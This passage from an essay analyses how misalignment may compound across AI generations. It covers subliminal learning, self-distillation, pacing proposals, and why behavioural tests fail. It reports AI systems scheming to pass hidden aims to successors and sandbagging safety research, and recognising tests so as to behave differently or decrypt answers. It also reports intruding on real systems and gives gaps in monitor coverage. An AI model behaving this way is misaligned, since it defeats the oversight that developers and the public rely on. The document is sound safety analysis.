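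A variation with school mathematics is closer to what companies do. The misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning, and a filter removed the 56% of its output that was wrong or looked even slightly misaligned. Students trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time. Some recommended murder or endorsed the elimination of humanity, although a person reading the training data would have found correct arithmetic and nothing resembling those answers.

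Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and training shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount t. If the student takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its shift s satisfies s·t ≥ 0. So the student never moves away from what the teacher learned, and it moves towards it except in the rare case where s·t is exactly zero.

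Suppose the student minimises squared error and the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change t. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jt, so gradient descent moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJt. The dot product of this step with t is a positive multiple of |Jt|², which can't be negative, so the step doesn't move the student away from the teacher. The choice of inputs only changes J, so training on number sequences can still pass on some of the trait. The theorem covers only a single small step, though, and doesn't predict how far the student will move towards the teacher over a whole training run.

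### What limits the transfer

The theorem requires a shared starting point, and the effect seems to require one too. When Cloud and colleagues paired different models, the trait usually didn't transfer. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share an initialisation. A company that pretrains a new model from scratch would therefore prevent this kind of transfer, but the exception suggests that companies do build successive products on the same base. Cloud and colleagues also think traits could transfer between different models if one had first learned to imitate the other, which is common in the industry.

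*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) casts more doubt on the danger. LoRA is a training method that uses less computation by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and adjusting a small set of added ones. In these experiments, subliminal learning disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead. It also weakened or vanished when they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, between training and testing. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new kinds of task it tested, but it also used LoRA, so its results don't show that the effect occurs without it. If the effect depends on LoRA, it probably matters little in pretraining, which adjusts every weight.

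### When the older model only grades

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (May 2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested whether it is safer to let the new model write its own training data and have the old one only score it. They trained teacher models to behave badly in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and then had them supervise well-behaved student models on harmless prompts. Some students learned from text the teacher had written, after a filter removed anything misaligned. Others wrote their own answers, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each word or word fragment the student chose.

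With Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Students that learned from the teachers' text reached 57.6%. Students that wrote their own text and had the teachers only score it reached 67.2%, so keeping the teachers' words out of the data made misalignment worse. Filtering misaligned answers out of the students' text before each update didn't help.

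The choice of data greatly affected how much misalignment transferred. When the prompts were competition mathematics problems, the two groups of students reached only 25.6% and 24.5%, despite having over six times as many examples. But the teacher determined where the misalignment appeared. On another model, Qwen3-14B, a teacher trained to give bad medical tutoring produced students that were misaligned 52.8% of the time when the answers in the data came from that same teacher, and 51.7% when they came from a model trained to write bad sports summaries. So inspecting the data can indicate something about how much misalignment will transfer, but predicting where it will appear requires knowing which model did the scoring.

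These teachers were far worse than any model a company would knowingly use. They also scored every fragment of text, which provides much more information than the single score per answer typical in reinforcement learning. An ordinary grader would probably pass on less. Still, the experiment suggests that a flawed model can do harm even if nobody trains on its writing.

### Ten generations of owls

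A flaw that passes to one successor may still disappear within a few more generations. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed the owl preference for ten generations. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour owls, had each write 30,000 number sequences, and kept only the sequences made up of digits and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those sequences, had it write the next set, and repeated the process.

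When asked to choose an animal, the three teachers always mentioned owls. The first generation of students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The untouched model never mentioned them in 300 attempts. The trait faded slowly, and more slowly as the chain got longer. Each generation kept on average about 86% of the previous one's rate up to the fifth generation, and about 93% after that. Apart from the filter, nothing was done to remove the trait, so for this one trait the multiplier in the recurrence was a little under 1 without any real correction.

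More worryingly, the models could carry the trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt used throughout training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls completely. Yet the models' internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every prompt. The researchers then took the difference between a tenth-generation model's activity and the original's, and added it to the untouched original. Across the three chains, this made the original mention owls in 18.9% of its answers, even without the system prompt. A behavioural test run without that prompt would have missed the trait.

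This result comes from one harmless preference in one small model trained with LoRA. Vo and colleagues also chose two of the three chains because a high share of their teachers' output passed the filter. In another chain, whose teacher mostly answered in words, very little passed and the trait died out at once. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would disappear or level off.

### When traits grow

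In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits get stronger when each model learns from its predecessor's output. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. They counted a trait as growing if, in the fourth cycle or later, it scored at least 15 points higher on a 100-point scale than in the first trained model.

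In experiments that trained a fresh copy of the original model each time, traits mostly held steady or faded. Traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs with generated documents. With question-and-answer data, growth could depend on a difference of two training examples. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples and nearly vanished when it had learned from 26. When a trait did grow, the model's responses usually deteriorated as well. One model answered almost entirely in lucky emojis, which even an inattentive developer would notice.

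The result changed when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model. Each cycle taught the model to prefer its own latest answers to the original model's, much as a company might keep updating a product on feedback from users who like how it behaves. Traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, and the models mostly remained coherent, although their sentences got shorter. Restarting each cycle from the original model removed nearly all of the growth. They suggest limiting how long developers keep building on the same weights.

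Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that misalignment can grow in models with no apparent flaw at the start. They began with models that refused or safely answered each of 20 harmful requests. They then trained each model to give, without a cue, the answers it would have given with a short cue such as the word "Excellent". After each update, the updated model produced the training answers for the next one.

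On a separate benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, Qwen3 14B's compliance rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4 14B's from 26% to 94%. Feedback from a simulated user who praised the model's early refusals also raised Qwen3's compliance, to as much as 64%. The models did as well as before on mathematics and on following instructions, so ordinary capability tests would not have detected the problem. Compliance rose more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 32 billion parameters.

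Abdel Sadek and colleagues think that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer, where much of a model's safety training has its effect, and that repetition amplifies this change. Harmless prompts caused the problem when the researchers selected them with a mathematical search, but not when they were chosen at random. The researchers reported results from close to each model's worst point, and with enough further training the models produced nonsense. Each "round" was an update to the same model, with no safety training in between, so it was a much smaller change than a new generation of a commercial model. The experiment is best taken as evidence that e, the supply of new flaws, can come from training that looks entirely safe.

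The experiments suggest that restarting from a clean model makes a large difference. Traits mostly held steady or faded in the chains that restarted, but grew when training continued from the same weights. However, restarting removes only what is in the weights. The new model still goes through the same training code, and perhaps the same graders and evaluations, under a research plan that the old model helped write. The experiments tested only data and grading, so they provide little evidence about the size of r for the other routes.

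### The misalignment cycle

All of this can happen by accident, but Pistillo and colleagues describe a misalignment cycle that would be deliberate. An agent with hidden aims passes them on to its successor, which does the same. The agent could tamper with training and evaluations, and it could also quietly do bad work on safety research so that people lack the tools to notice. It would both raise r and lower d, and it would choose the flaws that people are least likely to find.

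Pistillo and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that d is already low for flaws of this kind. First, standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as Hacker-Opus. Second, Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that those 50 represent 0.0001% or less of everything the agents do. They also expect human review to weaken as agents move from carrying out research to choosing its goals, because people may then no longer know what the agents are pursuing, as well as how they are pursuing it.

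The cycle would not be easy for an agent to carry out. Pistillo and colleagues stress that no company has a clear method for training a model that reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. An agent trying to pass on its own goals would have the same problem. Subliminal learning might help, since it requires no skill when the two models share a base, but the students in those experiments picked up only part of the trait, and in the owl chains it faded. An agent that fails to reproduce its exact aims could still leave its successor misaligned in some other way. That would be bad for people, but it would make a coordinated plan across generations less likely.

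Anthropic warns that misalignment could compound under full recursive self-improvement, and this wouldn't require a plan. The company says it is unsure what would happen to alignment in that scenario, and that the models might instead be aligned and capable enough to find solutions people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they can't. It adds that people may be unable to build the tools to tell "which trendline we are actually on". The table shows the same difficulty, since a count that will level off and one that will explode look rather similar for the first ten generations.

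### Retraining, testing and correction

The natural reply is that developers retrain, test and correct each generation, so they have a fresh chance to remove every flaw.

A post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that the company's models improved substantially on a set of beneficial traits from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 that August and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If misalignment were compounding across the board, those scores should have fallen. Researchers have also found ways to block subliminal learning. The method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* identifies and prevents the transfer of a trait without anyone having to know the trait in advance. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses subliminal learning while keeping much of the improvement on the intended task.

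Alignment may even spread more easily than misalignment. When Askin and colleagues had well-behaved teachers supervise misaligned students, the students returned almost to normal under every training method tested. Misaligned teachers never made students quite as misaligned as themselves on average. The researchers suspect this is because the models had been through extensive safety training before the experiment.

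So r(1 − d) seems likely to be well below 1 for flaws that people can see. Forethought expects the same for narrow, noticeable behaviours, since a company can create training data against them, but thinks abstract attitudes and goals could be much harder to change quickly between generations. GPT-5.5 is a small example of how a company can improve what it measures and still pass on something else. It scored best on OpenAI's beneficial traits but also had the goblins.

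Retraining helps most when it brings in something from outside the chain of models. Askin and colleagues could repair their student models because they had a teacher they knew was aligned. A company whose data, graders and evaluations all come from one line of models would first have to find out whether any of these was sound enough to correct the rest.

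## How the speed of development changes the danger

Counting flaws by generation leaves out the calendar. Finding a flaw takes time, and the next model may be in training before anyone has found it, as GPT-5.5 was when OpenAI traced the goblins. The number of successors that a company builds on a flaw is therefore roughly:

successors built on the flaw ≈ time to find it / time between generations

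If a flaw takes six months to find, the company builds one successor on the flawed model when new generations arrive every six months, and six when they arrive every month.

If detection speeds up as much as development does, the ratio between them doesn't change. A company that makes a new model every month and finds its flaws within a month is no worse off on this measure than one that takes six months to make a model and six months to find its flaws.

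But detection may speed up less. Suppose that four of the six months needed to detect a flaw are spent analysing evidence and two are spent waiting for the flaw to appear in ordinary use. If agents make both development and analysis six times as fast, a new generation takes one month, but detection still takes about 2.7 months. The company then builds nearly three successors to a flawed system before it finds the flaw, up from one.

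### Whether people could read what the agents write

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how far human review could fall behind. A leading model on recent chips can write about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so ten thousand agents would write 10 million per second, or about a trillion per day. A thousand researchers, each reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, would read 600 million words a week, or roughly 100 million a day. The agents would therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read. If the number of agents grows with the world's computing power, by a factor of 3.3 each year, that ratio would reach about a million after four years.

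Lermen's agents run around the clock, which gives 42 hours of agent time for every hour a researcher spends reading. OpenAI's ratio in November was 5.7. At that ratio, agents writing as fast as Lermen's would still produce about 1,400 times what the staff could read, though real agents spend some of their time waiting for experiments.

It is much less clear that anyone needs to read everything the agents write. Nobody read every thought of the human researchers who used to do this work, and much of what agents write is dead ends and repeated attempts. A random sample can also catch common flaws, however much the agents write. If a flaw shows up in 1% of transcripts, a person who reads about 300 at random has a 95% chance of coming across it, whether there are ten thousand transcripts or ten billion, though they still have to recognise it. For a flaw that shows up in one transcript in a million,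 the same chance requires reading about three million, and when agents write millions of transcripts a day, actions that rare happen every day.

Lermen expects companies to use AI summaries, and cheap monitors that pass doubtful cases to better ones, rather than have people read everything. But the summaries would have to shrink the material about ten-thousandfold, and people tend to stop double-checking after the first few results prove correct. The arrangement also needs a trustworthy AI overseer, which alignment research has not yet produced. So the estimate is most useful as a measure of how much reviewers will depend on whatever system chooses what they read.

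### Whether safety research would speed up as much

If automation makes development a times as fast and detection b times as fast, the ratio of development speed to detection speed grows by a factor of a/b. Lermen argues that a will be larger, because capability research is easier to score. A model either passes a set of coding tests or it doesn't, and it can't easily fake a high score. On one such test, SWE-bench Verified, the best models' scores rose from around 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard to define, and a model that recognises a safety test can behave well just for its duration.

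Pachocki partly agrees. Current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and Pachocki warns that progress in alignment may not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough.

However, Pachocki also says that progress in capabilities and progress in safety have been closely intertwined. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was a safety technique that made early AI assistants possible, and chain-of-thought monitoring only became possible because of advances in reasoning. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Faster capability research could therefore speed up some safety research too.

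Agents can also make rapid progress on a safety problem that has a score, as they did in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors. But their method carried over poorly to production models, which suggests that the score left out something important. Whether a good score means the real problem is solved therefore seems to matter more than whether the research is on capabilities or safety, though safety research has more tasks where a good score doesn't mean that. Agents should greatly speed up the search for a known kind of bug, but they probably won't help people notice a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of any faster.

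### How fast automated research could go

The usual argument for very fast progress starts from a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems. If their ability to do AI research, C, improves at a rate proportional to itself (dC/dt = kC), it grows exponentially. Lermen notes that progress is already fast without this loop. The computing power available to AI companies doubles about every seven months, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. Together these double "effective compute" about every 3.7 months (1/7 + 1/8 ≈ 1/3.7).

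According to the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (정, 2026), 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Clark, wrote in a joint paper that AI could do most complex, months-long AI R&D projects within two years. They warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress happen in months.

Lermen acknowledges that the equation assumes automated research can overcome slow experiments, limited data, hardware shortages and diminishing returns to ideas. He cites the philosopher David Thorstad for the view that such obstacles could prevent explosive growth. Diminishing returns alone, where each advance is harder to find than the last, could greatly slow growth. If dC/dt = k√C, for example, ability eventually grows only with the square of time.

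Experiments take time however quickly an agent thinks. If a training run takes two months and agents can't shorten it, the development cycle can't fall below two months, and a flaw that takes six months to find reaches at most about three successors. This limit may be fairly soft. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR who thinks a very large part of the speed-up in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. Greater efficiency lets companies run more experiments on the same chips. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August 2026, although a count of experiments doesn't measure how much anyone learned from them.

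The sceptics' best recent evidence is about judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed in ways that could mislead a model. For each paper, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for computing and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

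The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them based on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of the model credits. They had also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded to these reviews by adding caveats.

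Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same failures.

Stronger models have since come out, and there was evidence in the other direction even at the time. In *Import AI 467*, Clark discusses the shadow evaluations alongside ten open problems in mathematics and computer science that OpenAI solved with an early version of Astra. Clark thinks the solutions could be a sign of creative intuition, or could show that AI can solve extremely hard problems once people have chosen the direction. Solutions in mathematics are easy to check, so the results fit Lermen's argument about scoring.

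The shadow evaluations are less reassuring about catastrophe than about speed. An agent that presents a weak negative result as a finding, and responds to criticism by adding a caveat, may not produce an intelligence explosion, but it could still fill a company's research record with mistakes, especially if nobody who has spent months on the same question grades its work.

### Danger at an ordinary pace

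The misalignment cycle that Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research describe requires agents that can influence their successors' training and evaluation without people noticing. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and would still happen with one generation a year, though more slowly.

The same is true of accidents. In the earlier recurrence for flaws, the growth condition r(1 − d) ≥ 1 contains no measure of time, so a slower company would go through the same sequence over more years. The ratio of detection time to generation time applies only if somebody eventually finds the flaw. If nobody does, speed affects only how soon the harm arrives.

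People can lose understanding at any speed. An engineer who stops reading code because an agent reads it will forget how the codebase works whether the next model is due in a month or a year. Faster development makes the danger worse mainly by leaving less time to notice a flaw and respond, so evidence against an intelligence explosion weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

### Proposals to set the pace

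In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, and Clark lists chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. They warn that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, though they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They want the effort to be international because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

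Pachocki went further in September and said that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. But Pachocki also said that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against other AI, which may be the best reason to keep moving quickly.

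It was still unclear what a slowdown would involve. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to do it. Several more specific proposals appeared that month.

A waiting period bears most directly on the ratio. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a pause in AI development but wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Without a wait, the company that makes a new generation every month and needs six months to find a flaw builds six successors on that flaw. If each model had to wait 90 days before helping with the next, generations would come about four months apart, and the number of flawed successors would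 fall to one or two. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait, which would reduce the number to about four.

This calculation somewhat overstates the proposal's benefit, because flaws in shared training code or evaluations would still reach models that the company builds during the wait. The wait would also delay powerful AI less than its length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would push back the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months, even if the rule applied to every small improvement from January 2027. For a 14-day wait, the projected delay is two weeks. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

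In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the inputs to research. Companies would log how they use their computing power and publish the totals, so that outsiders could check whether they had moved computing power out of capability research. In the main example, a company cuts capability research from 66% of its computing power to 20%.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Pachocki (2026) had recommended perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

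Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But OpenAI didn't say where the threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a threshold tied to monitoring could stop a company that can't monitor its models. Without a number or an enforcer, though, each company would decide for itself whether it had reached the threshold.

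Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning has taught it to write code or solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes the model capable. Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. This shift could be quite harmful, since reward hacking and the accidental grading of models' reasoning both arose in reinforcement learning.

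### Whether slower work would restore understanding

Slower development would give people more time to find flaws, but wouldn't by itself restore the understanding they have lost. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research is cut from 66% of computing power to 20%, a factor of 3.3. If the agents' output falls in proportion, Lermen's thousand researchers would face 3,000 times as much as they can read, instead of 10,000 times. But computing power grows by a factor of 3.3 each year, so after about a year the agents would be writing as much as before.

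A slowdown helps more if people use the time to learn something that lasts. During a 90-day wait, staff could trace how a new model got its training data and rewards, and have someone other than the agents that built it explain the important choices. Over a longer period, researchers might develop much better ways to read a model's internals. If the staff spend the wait on other work, the company will have only postponed the problem, because they will understand the model no better at the end.

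The condition for going faster again matters as much as the length of the delay. Kaplan says the aim of common limits is to hold companies back until they reach a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. A milestone is better than a fixed delay because a company can't meet it just by waiting. But a company might pass a monitoring test by using AI monitors, even if its staff knew very little about how the model was made. To restore process understanding, a pacing rule would have to test for it, perhaps with the oral examinations that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

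Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time it would take to make the risks very small. Amodei believes that people can do it without stopping development if they make the right choices. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

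## How far behavioural testing can replace understanding

A company whose staff no longer understand how its models are made can still watch what the models do. Behavioural testing means judging a model by what it does on chosen inputs, without looking at how it works. If enough tests could show that a model is safe, people could do without much of the understanding that automation takes away.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

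Medicine provides the strongest case for relying on tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and psychiatrists still can't fully explain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors use both drugs because patients who take them do better.

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended medical AI that is accurate but unexplained, and called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He argued that medicine's theories are often worse guides than its trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but when researchers gave beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took it were more likely to get the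 disease and more likely to die. A hospital that rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic systems because nobody can explain it may therefore lose patients for the sake of an explanation that could easily have been false.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that accuracy in a test doesn't guarantee better health for patients, because the outcome also depends on what doctors do with the system's advice. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even minor mistakes, especially if they can't see how it works. A less accurate system that doctors understand might therefore save more lives. This is a good objection to measuring only accuracy, but it is partly an argument for better tests, since a trial that measured patients' health would include the effects of doctors' reactions.

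Later papers have narrowed the disagreement. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. A 2025 review by Blackman and co-authors finds the case against black boxes compelling for systems that act autonomously, but not for unexplained medical AI in general. AI agents that run experiments by themselves are closer to the autonomous systems.

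London's defence was also conditional on regulators limiting each system to specific tasks on which people have tested it, and discouraging other uses. The tests should use several sets of data and compare the system with ordinary care. An agent that switches between writing training code and designing safety experiments isn't limited in this way.

One of London's own examples suggests that testing depends on some understanding of the process that produced the data. A neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The network would have passed a test on hospital records, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home might have killed people. London argues that the network answered one question well and nobody should have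 used it for a different one. That seems right, but people could only tell the two questions apart because they knew how hospitals had treated the patients in the data.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

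(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Showing that the rate is below one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million failure-free trials. If people use the model a billion times a day, a rate of one in a million still means 1,000 failures a day.

AI developers can run far more trials than drug companies can. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at once in August 2026. Together they would complete three million hours of work in about four days, so they could show a rate below one failure per million hours in that time. But running so many agents also makes failures more frequent. At exactly one failure per million hours, the 30,000 agents together would fail about once every 33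 hours.

Engineers ran into this problem long ago with aircraft software. A common target for the most dangerous failures is one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion failure-free hours to show that software meets this target, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody could establish such rates by testing. They added that running several separately written versions of a program doesn't solve the problem, since nobody can assume that the versions fail independently.

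Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If testers start with no idea of a system's failure rate and then see it run for some time without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for the same time again without failing. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next m trials all succeed after n successes is about n/(n + m), which is one half when m equals n. To be much more confident, testers need some other reason to trust the system, such as knowledge of its design or a check against an exact specification.

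Behavioural tests provide almost no evidence about very rare failures. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that causes a disaster once in a billion uses. The model then passes three million trials. Even a flawed model would pass them all 99.7% of the time, so the probability of the flaw only falls from 10% to about 9.97%. At a billion uses a day, such a flaw would cause a disaster about once a day. Whether to release the model therefore depends almost entirely on the evidence behind the original 10% estimate, and knowledge of how the developer made the model is one of the few possible sources of that evidence.

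If a developer retrains a model that failed in trials, the result is a different model, and strictly speaking the count of trials starts again from zero. A company that makes a new generation every month also has at most a month to build up each model's test record.

### Three assumptions that AI models break

This arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the trials are independent, and that the system doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. Drug trials meet these conditions reasonably well, but tests of AI models often don't.

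Alignment tests are particularly hard to make realistic. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that a test of ability has to establish what a model can do, while a test of alignment has to establish what it will do when it gets the chance to misbehave. Testers therefore have to create or imitate that chance, and Anthropic acknowledges that a simulated deployment never perfectly copies a real one. Some misbehaviour may also appear only in situations that no tester foresaw.

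The product in use can also differ from the model that people tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems without permission. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but they had mistakenly left it connected to the open internet. It was also running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic says its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe, and it has since added new tests. In September 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because these and similar incidents had made it less certain.

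Trials of a model are also much less independent than they look. Suppose a company runs three million trials by writing 3,000 scenarios and having an AI system produce 1,000 variations of each. If all the variations of a scenario give the same result, the company effectively has 3,000 trials, and the bound on the failure rate is one in a thousand instead of one in a million. Partial correlation also weakens the bound. Survey statisticians correct for similar answers within a group by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of the group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.1, three million trials are equivalent to about 30,000 independent ones, and the bound is roughly one in 10,000.

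Failures in use are also correlated. Millions of copies of a model share the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail, such as a popular new software tool, could make all of them fail on the same day. An average failure rate of one in a million might mean a few scattered failures every hour, or years of good behaviour followed by a huge number of failures in one afternoon.

BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, where some of its answers have leaked. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out that it was taking this test and decrypted the answers. A high score from such a run shows an impressive ability, but not the one the test was meant to measure. The paper also describes new ways in which test results can leak between runs, so that agents contaminate each other's results.

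### Models that recognise tests

Many AI models can detect, at least some of the time, when people are testing them. This evaluation awareness could undermine the whole comparison with medicine, because a drug can't detect whether the person taking it is in a trial.

The simplest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to count how often it mentions in writing that it may be in a test, but this misses a great deal. Lermen cites results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing the developer's tests of the new model. The model mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, but probes of its internal activity detected signs of awareness in 29%. Written mentions also vary a lot between models. They appeared in around 9% of audits of Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more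 often than its predecessors.

Newer system cards use a stricter measure based on the model's internals. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected something it chose to do. In November 2026, Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) quotes these figures from the system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and criticises the card for giving little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% hardly matters if the model merely became more formal, but if it avoided sabotage that it would otherwise have attempted, the audit is very weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think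 it is being tested.

To check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers identify the pattern of internal activity that represents being in a test and reduce it while the model runs. In Mythos Preview, this modestly increased misaligned behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, summarising the model's system card, reports that the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it and with harmful system prompts, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. That is fairly reassuring about loss of control, which would probably involve those last three behaviours. In Opus 4.7, however, the same kind of intervention increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

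These experiments are hard to interpret. The intervention may leave some awareness of being tested in place, which would make the true effect larger, or it may disturb the model in other ways that cause some of the extra misbehaviour. Awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. Across six interventions on Mythos Preview, more awareness generally went with more misbehaviour. Lermen also cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models were more likely to produce unsafe output when they thought they were being tested. The cybersecurity incidents fit this pattern, since a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may treat attacking them as harmless.

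An outside experiment on Fable 5.2 found a much larger effect (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, the model took a shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line to the start of the prompt, describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced the rate to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous model, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it).

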